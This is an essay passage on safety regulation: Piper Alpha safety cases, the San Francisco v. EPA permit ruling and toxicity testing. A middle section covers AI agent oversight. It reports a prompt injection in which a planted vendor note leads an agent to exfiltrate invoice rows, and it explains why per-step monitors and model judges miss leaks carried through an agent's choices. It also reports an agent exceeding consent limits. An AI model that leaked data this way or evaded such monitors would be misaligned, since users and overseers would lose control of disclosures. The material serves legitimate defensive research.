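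His largest change concerned the approval of the whole platform. Under the new regime, an operator had to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that its installation was safe to run, and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. The operator had to demonstrate that:

- its system for managing safety was adequate
- it had identified the potential major hazards and controlled them
- people on board would have a temporary refuge in an emergency, and a safe way to leave

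HSE took over offshore safety in April 1991, and regulations in 1992 made safety cases a legal requirement. New installations could not start operating until HSE had accepted their safety cases.

Cullen preferred rules that set goals over rules that prescribed equipment. For example, he wanted each operator to show that it had adequately guarded against the hazards from its pipelines, by whatever means, and did not call for an immediate requirement to fit undersea shut-off valves to every pipeline.

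As with the leaking tube at San Onofre, an operator preparing a safety case can plan for a result without predicting its cause. It can assume that gas will leak and catch fire, whichever jobs combined to release it, and work out whether the crew would survive. Occidental's managers knew enough to ask that question. Consultants had warned them in 1986 that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight, and early in 1988 one of the company's own engineering managers had reported that such a fire could bring down the structure within 10 to 15 minutes. The managers relied on shutdown valves and a limited sprinkler system, and the first explosion made both useless. If a regulator had required them to show that these would still work after an explosion, they would have struggled to do so.

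A safety case can only cover hazards that the operator has identified, although there are far fewer ways to destroy a platform than ways for 124 jobs to interact. Smallman (1994), in *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, called the regulations a major step in the right direction but saw gaps, including difficulties with quantifying risks and managing change. The night shift also could not have learned from a safety case accepted months earlier that PSV-504 was in the workshop. They still needed a permit system for that, and engineers can build one for a platform because its drawings show which valve protects which pump. AI agents also combine individually approved steps, but there is usually no such drawing to show which steps affect each other.

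## A scheduling assistant in 2026: approved steps that add up to a breach

Many programs that supervise AI agents approve or block one step at a time, much as each permit on Piper Alpha covered one job. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that approving every step does not amount to approving the task. They prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time will either miss one kind of breach or raise false alarms.

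The example is a scheduling assistant that can read its user's calendar. The user asks it to find a time for a team meeting next week and allows it to share when the user is free or busy. The times it proposes may therefore depend on whether a slot is free, but not on why a slot is busy. If the user has a confidential interview on Tuesday morning, colleagues may learn only that the user is busy then.

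### Slot 10 or slot 11

The assistant takes three steps. It collects the calendar entries, aggregates them into free and busy slots, and reports a free slot to the team. Now compare two versions of the same week that differ only in the reason for one busy slot:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | include 10 and 11 | the same as in run A |
| Reason for the busy slot | ordinary meeting | confidential interview |
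| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |
| Result of checking each step | all three allowed | all three allowed |

Both times, the assistant offers a free slot without mentioning the interview. Pandey and colleagues rebuilt this workflow in LangGraph, a widely used framework for agents, with a guard that checked each step for tool permission, declared purpose, source of data and consent. The guard allowed all three steps in both runs.

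The leak is visible only when someone compares the two runs. The information the assistant was entitled to use is the same in both, so unless it chooses at random, only the confidential reason can explain why it switched from slot 10 to slot 11. A colleague who had noticed the habit could take an offer of slot 11 as a sign that the user had something confidential scheduled.

The assistant need not be malicious or hacked. Suppose the busy slot comes just before slot 10. An assistant that leaves a gap after interviews, because interviews overrun, would produce these two runs. A human secretary might do the same without anyone objecting, and one such offer reveals very little. But the user set a limit, and the assistant broke it without taking any step that a guard would have grounds to block.

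### When one run contains the whole breach

Most harmful combinations are easier to catch than this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then ask to send it to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. But the whole breach happens within one run, so a monitor that tracks where the contents of report.csv came from can block the transfer.

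Memory can also narrow permissions that are too broad. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy checker for agents, uses the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". An allowlist for this task has to include the tools for listing transactions and sending money, and an agent with both could pay anyone any amount. A rule with memory can require the agent to list last week's transactions first, then allow a payment only if the recipient is a sender on that list and the amount also appears there.

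Computer scientists call rules like these safety properties, using "safety" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. A safety property forbids a specific bad event. If a run breaks the rule, the bad event happens at a particular step, and nothing the program does later can undo it. "Never start pump A while its safety valve is off" is a safety property.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a program that must not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor needs only two states to enforce this. It starts in "no file read", in which the program may do anything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to "file read" and from then on halts the program if it tries to send a message. Reading and sending are each harmless alone, but the monitor can stop the combination because it remembers whether the program has read a file.

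Pandey and colleagues tested a guard with memory on a live Qwen3-30B agent doing a calendar task. The user's consent limited how much the agent could disclose in total, and each disclosure was acceptable by itself. With no guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose made no measurable difference (20 of 60), because every disclosure fit the purpose. The guard with memory, which kept a running total and enforced the limit, reduced the count to 0 of 60 and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs.

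The zero result is nearly guaranteed because a guard that counts correctly cannot let the total pass the limit. The comparison with the intent check is more informative because it shows that examining each step more closely does not replace adding the steps up.

Hossain and colleagues provide independent evidence from longer chains of actions. Their monitor records which files an agent derived from which others, and compares the combined effect with the user's original restriction. It caught 69 of 80 cumulative breaches (86.2%), but only 16 (20.0%) without its running record of what had already happened. When it could block actions, the number of attacked runs with forbidden effects fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. The agents also completed slightly fewer harmless tasks out of 120, down from 104 to 100 for the first and from 110 to 106 for the second.

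These results depend on a complete record. When parts of the record were missing, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 breaches. It also blocked actions whose history it could not trace, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%.

People who approve an agent's actions need the history too. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Those who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original restriction and a full log approved 32.5%. Another group saw the same facts arranged around a statement of what the action and the earlier steps would do together, and approved 24.2%.

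The difference between the log and the statement could be due to chance. Real approvers would also see far fewer unsafe requests, which would probably make them less alert. Still, the fall from 55.0% is large enough to suggest that asking a human to approve the next step, as many agent products do, leaves out most of what the human needs. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved about one unsafe request in four.

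### Rules about more than one run

Schneider proved that a monitor that follows a single run and can stop it can enforce only safety properties. Basin et al. (2012) note that these include access rules that depend on what someone has done before. The monitor has access only to the steps so far, not to what the program will do next or would have done with different inputs. It therefore cannot guarantee that every customer who pays will eventually get the service, because at any moment the service may still come. It also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as a deadline in seconds, because halting the program does not stop the clock.

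A monitor that checks each run separately also cannot exactly enforce a ban on leaking information. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the message would have been in another run, where the secret was different. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, but it may then stop harmless runs too. For example, the rule against sending after reading stops a program from emailing a file's contents, but it also stops the program from emailing anything else once it has read the file.

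In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for rules about several runs and developed a general theory of them. An ordinary rule, which they call a trace property, specifies which individual runs are acceptable, so it is a set of runs. A system obeys the rule if all of its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty specifies which whole systems are acceptable. Since a system is described by the set of runs it can produce, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs.

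One example is a service contract that promises an average response time of at most one second across all runs. A very slow run does not break the contract if the other runs are fast enough, so nobody can tell from one run alone whether the contract was kept.

A hyperproperty is called *k*-safety if *k* runs are always enough to demonstrate a breach. Suppose a system splits a password into three parts and must never output all three. Three runs that each output a different part break the rule together, although no single run reveals the whole password. The scheduling rule is 2-safety, because two runs are enough to demonstrate the leak.

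A monitor that kept a log across runs would catch the leaked password, because all three runs happen. The scheduling leak is harder to catch because the user has only one calendar for next week, so there is no second run to compare unless someone reruns the assistant on a copy of the calendar with a different reason filled in.

### The purpose condition and a short proof

Pandey and colleagues divide what a user authorises for a whole task into five parts. The agent has to stay within the task, let its disclosures depend only on what the purpose allows, avoid forbidden sources, keep within the user's consent, and use delegated authority only after a fresh check. They treat four of these as rules that a well-equipped monitor can enforce within one run. The exception is the rule about purpose, which they write as a condition on a set *S* of runs. For every two runs *t* and *t′* in *S*:

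$$\mathrm{low}(t)=\mathrm{low}(t')\ \text{ and }\ D(\mathrm{hi}(t))=D(\mathrm{hi}(t'))\ \Rightarrow\ \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t))=\alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t'))$$

- low(*t*) is the declared purpose and the other inputs that are not sensitive
- hi(*t*) is the sensitive information the agent may read, here the full calendar
- *D* picks out the part of that information on which disclosures may depend, here whether each slot is free or busy
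- obs(*t*) is what the agent discloses to others
- *α* picks out the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy, here the slots offered, any reason or label attached, the level of detail and the recipient

If two runs have the same ordinary inputs and the same authorised view of the sensitive data, the agent must disclose the same thing in both. Runs A and B break this condition because the offers differ even though the free and busy slots match.

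The proof that a monitor of single runs cannot police this condition takes three steps:

1. Take any run *t* and imagine a system that can produce only that run. The condition then compares *t* with itself, the disclosures are equal, and the system complies.
2. A monitor of single runs decides from *t* alone. If it flags *t*, it flags a compliant system, which is a false alarm.
3. So a monitor that never raises a false alarm cannot flag any run, and it detects no breach of the condition.

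The calendar example leads to the same conclusion without relying on an assistant with only one possible run, which nobody deploys. An honest assistant might ignore the reasons and always offer the latest free slot, which happens to be slot 11. In the week with the interview, it takes the same three steps and makes the same offer as the leaky assistant. Any monitor that blocks the leaky assistant in that week, however sophisticated, must also block the honest one, because their actions are identical. Similarly, an honest assistant that always offers the earliest free slot would match the leaky one in the other week.

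A monitor can still be useful even though the theorem rules out a perfect one. If the assistant wrote in its working notes that it was avoiding slot 10 because of the interview, a monitor that flagged the note would probably be right. The same monitor would miss an assistant that kept the reason out of its notes.

The difficulty also disappears if the assistant has no choice to make, for example because the rules oblige it to offer the earliest free slot. A monitor can check that in each run, and any run that passes is free of the leak. Pandey and colleagues prove more generally that the purpose rule requires comparing runs only if the other rules leave the agent some freedom over what it discloses. A permit to weld one bracket leaves very little such freedom, but most users want to leave an agent more.

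Language models often choose partly at random. An assistant that tossed a coin between slots 10 and 11 would break the condition as written, even though its offers would reveal nothing. For such agents, Pandey and colleagues instead require statistical independence, meaning that the chance of each offer must not change with the hidden reason. Testing this takes many runs of each kind, and no finite number of runs can make the result certain.

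### Nine models as judges

Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as the guard. Each model judged the runs one action at a time, in ten versions of the scenario, each repeated three times. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked nothing in any of their 30 trials. Kimi-K2.6 blocked an action in 3 of its 30.

Kimi's three blocks look like general caution, since it also blocked an action in 1 of 30 harmless trials. DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked an action in 2 of 30. The judges were not approving everything, since all nine blocked the agent in 30 of 30 trials when it tried to follow a planted instruction to forward information to an outsider.

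The same models did much better when they saw both runs. Eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

The theorem implies that no judge can reliably catch the leak one action at a time without also blocking harmless runs, so the models' failure to do so reveals little about them. Their success when shown both runs is more informative, though Llama's score of 17 shows that having the right evidence does not guarantee that a model will use it. But Pandey and colleagues do not report how often the models would have flagged a harmless pair, and a judge that flagged every pair would also have scored 30 of 30. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) studied related leaks and found that model monitors did no better than guessing when they only imagined the second run (50.4%). They did much better with a real second run and a rule for comparing the two (90.0%), but a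 rule to compare everything flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

Pandey and colleagues also surveyed six existing ways of controlling agents. They did not run the software, but credited each with everything its published design could plausibly support. Human approval of each tool call covered none of their eight kinds of breach. The two strongest designs, Fides and SAFEFLOW, covered seven, one of them with some false alarms. All six missed leaks like the one in the scheduling example. Fides's designers acknowledge that it does not prevent information from leaking through an agent's choices.

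### Agents that committed no breach

Agents may not leak information even when a monitor would be unable to catch the leak. In 80 trials of the scheduling task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no offers that depended on the hidden reason. It also ignored a planted instruction in 10 of 10 trials and kept to a narrow consent in 10 of 10. Gemma-4 never over-disclosed, with or without a guard, on the task where Qwen3-30B had done so in 22 of 60 runs.

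These results are encouraging, but the tests were small. With no leaks in 80 trials, the true rate could be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence, and with none in 10 it could be as high as 26%. Pandey and colleagues conclude that safety in their tests came from the model's behavior, not from the monitor, and that the next model may behave differently. A company that replaces the model behind its assistant would have to repeat the test, because its guard would approve a leaky model's steps too.

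### Searching for a breach instead of listing breaches

Listing harmful combinations of actions in advance soon becomes impossible. One of the small calendar models in the paper has 11 actions, so an agent can take seven in a row, with repeats allowed, in 11⁷ = 19,487,171 ways. No reviewer could read that many sequences, and real agents have more tools and take more steps.

Pandey and colleagues search for breaches instead of relying on the list. Their program, AL-SYNTH, uses no language model. It takes as input the starting situation, a description of each action (when it is permitted and what it changes) and the policy for the whole task. AL-SYNTH turns these into logical constraints and passes them to a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or reports that there are none. The solver looks for a sequence in which every step passes its own check but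 the end result breaks the policy. It tries shorter sequences first, so the first breach it finds has the fewest possible steps.

On the calendar model with 11 actions, this took between 0.02 and 0.07 seconds for sequences of up to twelve steps. Finding every breach was much slower. There was one breach at length three and 29,337 at length seven, and listing those 29,337 took 118 seconds. They make up only about 0.15% of all sequences of that length, so someone who checked sequences at random would mostly find harmless ones.

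The solver can find leaks in a similar way by comparing runs. AL-SYNTH places two copies of the system side by side and searches for a pair of runs with the same authorised information but different disclosures. This technique is older than AI agents. Clarkson and Schneider proved that any *k*-safety rule for a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of *k* copies running together, so tools built to search single runs can search for these breaches too. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) adds comparisons between runs to Alloy, a language for describing and testing software designs.

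A designer can therefore write down 11 actions and one policy, let the solver find a breach, tighten the rules to prevent it, and search again until the solver finds no breach in sequences up to a chosen length. Nobody has to write or maintain a list of 29,337 bad sequences by hand. If the designer adds a tool, the solver can repeat the search in seconds.

This is a strong reply to the claim that permits require a complete list. A stated policy can cover a sequence of actions that nobody has thought of, just as the hot-work category covers methods that nobody has listed.

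### What somebody still has to write down

The solver can find only the breaches that follow from the policy and the action descriptions it is given. Schneider noticed the same problem with his two-state monitor. The rule against sending after reading works only if the definition of "send" includes every way the program can send a message. He warned that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels" of the program, and that the people who write the rule have to identify them all. So a list is still necessary, but it now covers what each action can do instead of which sequences are bad.

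That list is much shorter and may well be manageable for an agent with a few narrow tools, though hardly for one with a browser. A tool's description can also be wrong. A model based on Services Australia's beliefs about its Medicare portal would have contained no action that returned non-public files, so a solver would have found no way for the agent to reach them.

The model also has to contain the facts that decide whether an action is allowed. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) study cases in which an agent's action looks appropriate because the agent has no access to the deciding fact. Their checker, Sentinel, applies each proposed action to a map of the organisation's data and tests whether the result breaks any stated condition. In their tests, it did substantially better than a checker that looked only at content. They present this result as showing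 what is possible once the checker has the relevant facts. An organisation still has to collect those facts and keep them up to date.

Policies are no easier to write than models of the actions. For the purpose condition, someone has to choose *D* and *α*, and Pandey and colleagues say this can take substantial human judgment in realistic work. They had trouble with *α* themselves. Their first analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a statistically significant leak, and so did a repeat of the test. But when they read the raw outputs, they saw that Claude had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that happened to appear in different phrasing.

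In that case *α* produced a false alarm because it included something irrelevant, but it could also leave out something relevant. If *α* covers the slots offered but not their order, an assistant could reveal the interview by changing the order, and the comparison would not detect it. Choosing *α* therefore means listing the ways a disclosure could carry information.

The evidence that searching works is also limited to small, synthetic models. Pandey and colleagues kept them small so they could check the solver against a program that tries every possibility, and the two agreed. This shows that the solver searches these models correctly, but not that the models describe any real calendar system. The search times come from a single model, and Pandey and colleagues say the times should not be read as a benchmark.

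Even with these limits, the search means that the people who issue permission no longer have to foresee the clever combination, which is the part people are worst at. They still have to know in advance what each tool can do and what the user wants to rule out. Knowing what each tool can do becomes hard again when an agent can write and run its own programs, because it can add tools that nobody has described.

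### Three ways to detect the leak and one to prevent it

Pandey and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants to detect leaks like the one in the scheduling example has three options:

- **Accept false alarms.** A guard can block or flag every offer that the assistant makes after it has read the reasons for busy slots. This catches the leak along with a great many harmless offers. FORGE, the policy checker that traces what may have influenced each message, would probably end up here if its rules treated the reasons as sensitive.
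- **Audit offline.** Testers can run the assistant many times on calendars that differ only in the reasons and compare the offers, as Pandey and colleagues did with Claude. The audit says how the assistant behaved on the cases tested, but it does not stop a leak in use.
- **Compare runs during use.** Before the assistant sends an offer, a monitor can run it again with a different reason and check whether the offer changes. This costs at least one extra run per offer, and more if the assistant chooses partly at random. Rerunning an agent is also much harder when its actions affect the outside world, since the second run must not send a second email or make a second payment.

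The offline audit seems the most practical of these for a scheduling assistant, because testers can invent as many calendars as they like and the assistant's answers have no real consequences. If an agent had a different task every day, the testers would have to guess which tasks and secrets to vary.

The alternative is to prevent the leak by giving the part of the assistant that writes to colleagues only authorised data. An ordinary program could reduce the calendar to a table of free and busy slots and pass on only that table. The table would be the same whatever the reason for a busy slot, so the choice of slot could not depend on the reason. Nobody would need to monitor the choice or list the ways the assistant might reveal the interview.

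This is probably the best solution where possible. It requires an extra run, and the assistant can no longer put the reasons to good use, such as by leaving a gap after an interview. The program that makes the table also has to be simple enough to trust. If it marked the hour after each interview as busy, the information would leak through the table.

It also requires someone to say in advance which data the answer may depend on. That is easy for a calendar but much harder for open-ended research, where the user doesn't yet know which sources will matter. When neither the steps nor the data can be settled beforehand, the only option left is to set conditions on the result and leave the method open, as American regulators did in parts of San Francisco's sewage permit.

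## San Francisco v. EPA, 2025: permits that set the result instead of the method

In 2019 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) renewed the permit for one of San Francisco's sewage plants and added two terms about the water the plant discharged into. Whatever method the city used, its discharges must not contribute to a violation of the sea's water quality standards. The terms therefore covered every way of polluting the water, including ways EPA had not thought of.

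San Francisco challenged the permit terms that set a result, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the city in March 2025 in *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Most of the Court's reasoning concerns the wording of one statute, but the justices also disagreed about whether it is fair and workable to hold someone to a result, a question that matters for any kind of permit.

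### What a discharge permit contains

The Clean Water Act of 1972 works as an allowlist, because nobody may discharge a pollutant into the waters of the United States without a permit from EPA or an authorised state agency.

Permits typically cap the quantity, rate or concentration of particular substances in the effluent, the water that leaves the plant. The permit writer starts with caps that a given treatment technology can achieve. If the river or bay would still fall short of its quality standards, the writer adds stricter caps, regardless of cost or whether the technology to meet them exists. A permit can also prescribe working practices and require the holder to test the effluent, keep records and report the results.

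The quality standards cover the river or bay itself, not the discharge into it. Each state decides what a body of water is for, such as swimming or fishing, and what condition it must be in for that use. The standards need federal approval, and they do not bind a discharger until a permit writer puts them into a permit in some form. The San Francisco case was about which forms the law allows.

A holder who follows every term of the permit counts as complying with the Act, a protection known as the permit shield. The shield is valuable because the government can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000 a day for each violation without proving fault, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for knowing or negligent violations. If a permit leaves out something that turns out to do harm, the shield generally protects the holder, and the public bears the harm. EPA therefore has good reason to want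 a term that covers whatever its list of caps has missed.

### Two terms about the ocean

San Francisco's Oceanside treatment plant serves about 250,000 people through 250 miles of sewers that carry both sewage and rainwater. Heavy rain can bring more water than the plant can treat, and the excess, which may include raw sewage, flows into the Pacific. Many large American cities have this problem, and building separate sewers is very expensive. Since 1994, EPA's policy has required these cities to adopt nine basic controls, then write and carry out a long-term plan.

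The first of the 2019 terms prohibited discharges that "cause or contribute to a violation of any applicable water quality standard". The second prohibited any treatment or discharge that created pollution, contamination or nuisance, as California's water code defines them. Neither term named a substance to limit or a step to take.

EPA argued that it needed outcome conditions when it lacked the information to write more specific terms. San Francisco understood its own sewer system better than EPA did, and it had not updated its long-term plan since 1991. This is a strong argument for outcome conditions in general. At San Onofre, the rule on plant changes worked only if an engineer imagined the failure beforehand, whereas a condition on water quality applies whatever the cause of the pollution. Offshore safety cases also leave much of the method open, but the regulator judges them in advance,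 while San Francisco would learn whether it had complied from the condition of the ocean after it discharged.

### Five votes to four

EPA's appeals board upheld the terms, and so did a divided federal appeals court. In the Supreme Court, the city first made a broad argument that every limit in a permit must be a limit on effluent. Eight justices rejected it because Congress had written "effluent limitations" in two subparagraphs of the Act and "any more stringent limitation" in the next, and they presumed the difference was deliberate. The argument would also have threatened the prescribed working practices that the city itself accepted.

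The Court accepted a narrower argument by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that EPA may not include permit terms that make a permit holder responsible for the quality of the water that receives its discharge. He called these terms "end-result" requirements.

The Act requires EPA to impose any stricter limitation that is necessary to "meet" the quality standards or required to "implement" them. Alito read "limitation" as a restriction that comes from outside. He argued that if EPA states only the result, the city's own plan is the restriction that directly governs it. He also took "implement" to mean concrete measures. A principal who told teachers to implement a state maths standard, he wrote, would hardly be happy if they just told pupils to make sure they passed the test.

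Alito's second argument was historical. Before 1972, federal officials had to start with a polluted body of water and work backwards to find who was responsible. That approach failed, and Congress replaced it with direct restrictions on dischargers. He found it implausible that Congress had kept the old approach through a few general words in the new Act.

He also thought that end-result terms would leave the permit shield with almost no protection to offer. A city could plan carefully, obey every specific term and still owe enormous penalties if the water fell below standard. Collecting the data to detect the fall might take months, and penalties would build up daily in the meantime. San Francisco already faced a claim for $10 billion in penalties in a separate case about its Bayside works.

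Finally, dozens or hundreds of dischargers may share a body of water, and the Act has no rule for dividing responsibility among them. EPA replied that Oceanside was the only facility discharging into that part of the Pacific. Alito answered that the same words cannot mean one thing for a single discharger and another for several.

Justice Alito wrote for the majority that if EPA lacked information, it could set a schedule for supplying it and refuse a permit until it arrived. In the majority's view, EPA must work out what steps a permit holder has to take, so the ruling returns the job of listing those steps to the agency that issues the permit.

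### Barrett's dissent

Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the four dissenters on this point. She thought the majority had misread the ordinary word "limitation", because a limit can set a result without specifying the method. An airline limits the weight of a suitcase without telling the passenger what to pack. A company can limit a branch's spending and let the manager decide how to use the budget, and a doctor can tell a patient to lose 20 pounds without prescribing a diet. She added that the dictionary entry Alito had quoted for "implement" begins with the broader meanings "carry out" and "accomplish".

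Barrett seems right about ordinary usage. Even a cap on copper in effluent sets a result and leaves the treatment plant to find a method, and nobody in the case doubted that EPA could impose such a cap.

Barrett also read the history differently. Under the old law, officials could sue only after the pollution had happened. They first had to hold a conference, give the state six months to act and call a public hearing. According to a Senate committee report, the federal government had started only one enforcement action before 1970. Barrett did not think terms about the receiving water would bring that system back, because a modern permit binds the holder in advance and those terms only supplement its specific caps.

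She read the permit shield as protecting a holder from changes in the regulations during the life of the permit, and from claims that the permit was too lenient. San Francisco would keep both protections. She accepted that a term about shared water could be unfair to a discharger who cannot control that water, but she wanted courts to strike down unfair terms one at a time, as arbitrary. San Francisco had made that argument in the appeals court and lost, and it did not ask the Supreme Court to review that ruling. Alito doubted that such challenges would protect anyone, because the penalties could become enormous before a court decided.

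Barrett argued on practical grounds that EPA cannot apply its expertise to facts it does not have. If it refused a permit, it might have to shut down a city's sewers. The Regulatory Review's *Shifting the Burden of Dirty Waters* likewise criticises the majority for assuming without evidence that EPA has enough resources. Barrett also expected delays for builders and others who rely on general permits, which cover a class of discharges in an area.

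Alito replied that no discharger had asked the Court to keep the end-result terms, and that many cities and trade groups wanted them removed. Their preference suggests that they feared open-ended penalties more than delays, but it is weak evidence of which rule would keep the water cleaner.

### A suitcase and an ocean

The meaning of "limitation", the 1972 repeal and the reach of the permit shield are matters of American water law, and Congress could change any of them. A company that sets terms for a contractor can ignore all three, but it would still have to think about notice, attribution, measurement and timing.

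Barrett's suitcase is an example of a workable outcome condition. The passenger alone packs the bag and can weigh it at home. Both sides accept the reading on the airport scale, and the airline catches an overweight bag before the aircraft leaves. If the airline instead told passengers only that the loaded aircraft must not be too heavy, and fined all of them if it was, the goal would be just as clear, but no passenger could do much to meet it.

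A permit condition therefore gives fair notice only if the holder can tell beforehand, at least roughly, whether a planned action would break it. San Francisco had a clear goal in the quality standards, but to comply with them it had to predict how a storm overflow would affect the ocean around an outfall more than three nautical miles offshore.

Responsibility for pollution is hard to assign even when everyone's discharges are known. Suppose a bay can safely absorb 10 units of a pollutant a day and three plants each discharge 4, for a total of 12. Each plant's discharge would be harmless alone, and the bay would stay within its limit if any one of them stopped. A ban on contributing to the breach would put all three in violation without specifying how much each must cut.

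Regulators can solve this by dividing the bay's capacity in advance into shares, which EPA calls wasteload allocations. Swietlik, Taft and colleagues explain in EPA's *Technical Support Document for Water Quality-based Toxics Control* how permit writers turn an allocation into a limit on one discharge. With equal shares, each works in the example could discharge 3⅓ units. The regulator still protects the bay, but each permit holder has to monitor only its own discharge.

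San Francisco had less reason than many dischargers would to complain about being blamed for others' pollution because, as Barrett pointed out, it was the only significant discharger at this outfall. After the ruling, the city still said in a statement that it was unlawful to punish permit holders for the quality of "a shared body of water", Inside Climate News reports in *Supreme Court Puts Another Limit on the EPA’s Ability to Protect Water*.

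To measure compliance with an outcome condition, somebody has to decide what to sample, where and how often, and the condition protects only what they check. An oxygen reading leaves little to argue about, but people can disagree in good faith about whether something is a nuisance.

A fine can't remove sewage from the sea. The threat of a fine can prevent a violation, but only if the permit holder sees the violation coming, so it deters least where permit holders get little warning. Late discovery also makes the size of the penalty somewhat arbitrary. At $25,000 a day, a violation could cost $2.25 million if it goes unnoticed for 90 days, but half that if someone spots it after 45.

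A gentler way to use a result is to let it trigger a review of the permit. Under EPA's policy on sewer overflows, once a city's long-term plan is in operation, its permit should contain a clause that lets the regulator reopen and change the terms if the controls fail to protect the water. Nobody has to foresee the failure, and the holder gets new instructions before it faces any penalty. But the water stays dirty in the meantime. That delay may be tolerable for an overflow that recurs every winter, but a review would be useless against a single catastrophic release.

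### Testing the effluent on living organisms

EPA also uses an outcome condition that is much closer to the suitcase example. It is based on whole effluent toxicity testing, in which a laboratory exposes living organisms to the effluent itself and records the effects. Chemical caps cover only the chemicals on the list, and a city's drains carry many more substances than any permit names. Their joint effect is also hard to calculate, because the effects of poisons in a mixture can add up, partly cancel out or make each other worse.

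To test for chronic effects, which appear over a longer exposure, the laboratory mixes effluent with clean water at several strengths. It keeps young fish or small crustaceans in each mixture, often for about a week, and keeps a control group in clean water. It then compares how many survive, how much they grow and, for some species, how many young they produce. The highest strength with no detectable effect is the no-observed-effect concentration, or NOEC. Dividing 100 by this figure gives the toxicity in chronic toxic units:

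$$\mathrm{TU_c} = \frac{100}{\mathrm{NOEC}\ (\%\ \text{effluent})}$$

Suppose the animals do as well as the control group in 25% effluent, but not in the next stronger mixture. The effluent then has a toxicity of 100/25 = 4 chronic units. If effluent makes up 20% of the river after mixing, the exposure in the river is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 units. Swietlik and colleagues recommend that this exposure not exceed 1.0 for the most sensitive of at least three species, so this discharge passes.

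The calculation compares 20% with 25%. Animals in the river live in a weaker mixture than the strongest one that did no visible harm in the laboratory. In a drought, though, the same effluent might make up 30% of the river, and the exposure would rise to 1.2 even though the works had changed nothing.

Permit writers can deal with this by choosing a river flow in advance and calculating the limit from it. If they assume that effluent makes up 20% of the river, the works may discharge up to 1/0.2 = 5 chronic units. Real limits need more care, because effluent varies from day to day and may not mix quickly. The calculation also assumes that the water upstream isn't already toxic.

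The works now has a number for its own pipe, and the sample contains nobody else's discharge. It can get a result in about a week, probably long before anyone would notice a decline in the river's fish, and at a low cost compared with a study of the whole river. The two sides can also agree on how to run the test, because EPA's rule *Whole Effluent Toxicity* (1995) set out standard procedures. Inspectors who follow EPA's *Interim Revised NPDES Inspection Manual* (2017) check the laboratory's quality control as well as the discharger's own monitoring.

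When an effluent sample fails a toxicity test, the harm appears in a tank, where it does little damage, before anyone has to know the cause. Chemists can then treat portions of the effluent to remove one group of substances at a time and repeat the test to see whether the toxicity has gone. EPA lists a three-part set of manuals for finding the cause this way. In a permit-to-work system, by contrast, the issuer has to identify the hazard before choosing a precaution.

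This works because the test animals react quickly to a wide range of poisons, including unlisted ones. An outcome condition on something as large and slow to change as an ocean needs a stand-in of this kind. Diluting the effluent with water from the actual river can make the test more realistic. SETAC's *Whole Effluent Toxicity Testing*, a paper from a society of environmental scientists, explains that the test can then account for changes in the discharge as it mixes.

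### Harm that the animals do not show

The test also depends on a list, in this case of species and effects. A substance can pass if it harms only species the laboratory doesn't test, or if it builds up in fish over years or causes cancer in the people who eat them. A federal complaint against San Francisco alleges scum and floating toilet paper in Mission Creek, which are offensive but not necessarily toxic to crustaceans. A sample taken in a dry week also shows little about what the treatment plant discharges during a storm.

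Swietlik and colleagues warn that no single approach is enough to protect aquatic life and human health. A 1989 regulation requires regulators to combine toxicity tests with limits on individual chemicals, and the manual recommends adding surveys of river life as methods become available.

A test result is also less certain than the reading on an airport scale. "No observed effect" means only that the laboratory did not detect one. A small or noisy test is more likely to miss real harm, so a dirty effluent can get a better score. One remedy is to presume that the effluent is toxic until the data show otherwise.

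An options paper in the archive of NACWA, the association of American public wastewater agencies, records other disputes from the programme's earlier years, including how to allow for variation between tests and whether a limit should account for harm from an imbalance of salts. Unlike the pollution of a bay, these problems can be investigated by repeating a test in a laboratory.

### What has changed since March 2025

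The appeals court struck out the two terms and sent the permit back to EPA, according to the order in FindLaw's *City and County of San Francisco v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. Lawyers disagreed about how much else the Supreme Court's ruling would change. In Bloomberg Law's *High Court Rejects EPA Sewage Permits in San Francisco Win*, Kevin Minoli, a partner at the law firm Alston & Bird, said it upended EPA's 50-year-old approach to writing permits, while Dave Owen, a law professor in San Francisco, said it was "not a blockbuster decision" and would have little effect on the city's water system.

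Many older permits still contain end-result terms, and the Act lets private citizens sue dischargers who break their permits. National Law Review's *Did CCSF Actually Change Anything*, an article for dischargers, describes a suit by the environmental group San Francisco Baykeeper against the city of Sunnyvale. The city argued that the Supreme Court had voided end-result terms. Judge Davila held instead that the ruling concerned what EPA may put into a permit, and that a 1995 appeals court decision still allowed citizens to enforce whatever a permit already contained.

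If other courts agree, dischargers will remain liable under existing permit terms until the issuer removes them, even though EPA can no longer write such terms. According to the article, the question is likely to be appealed.

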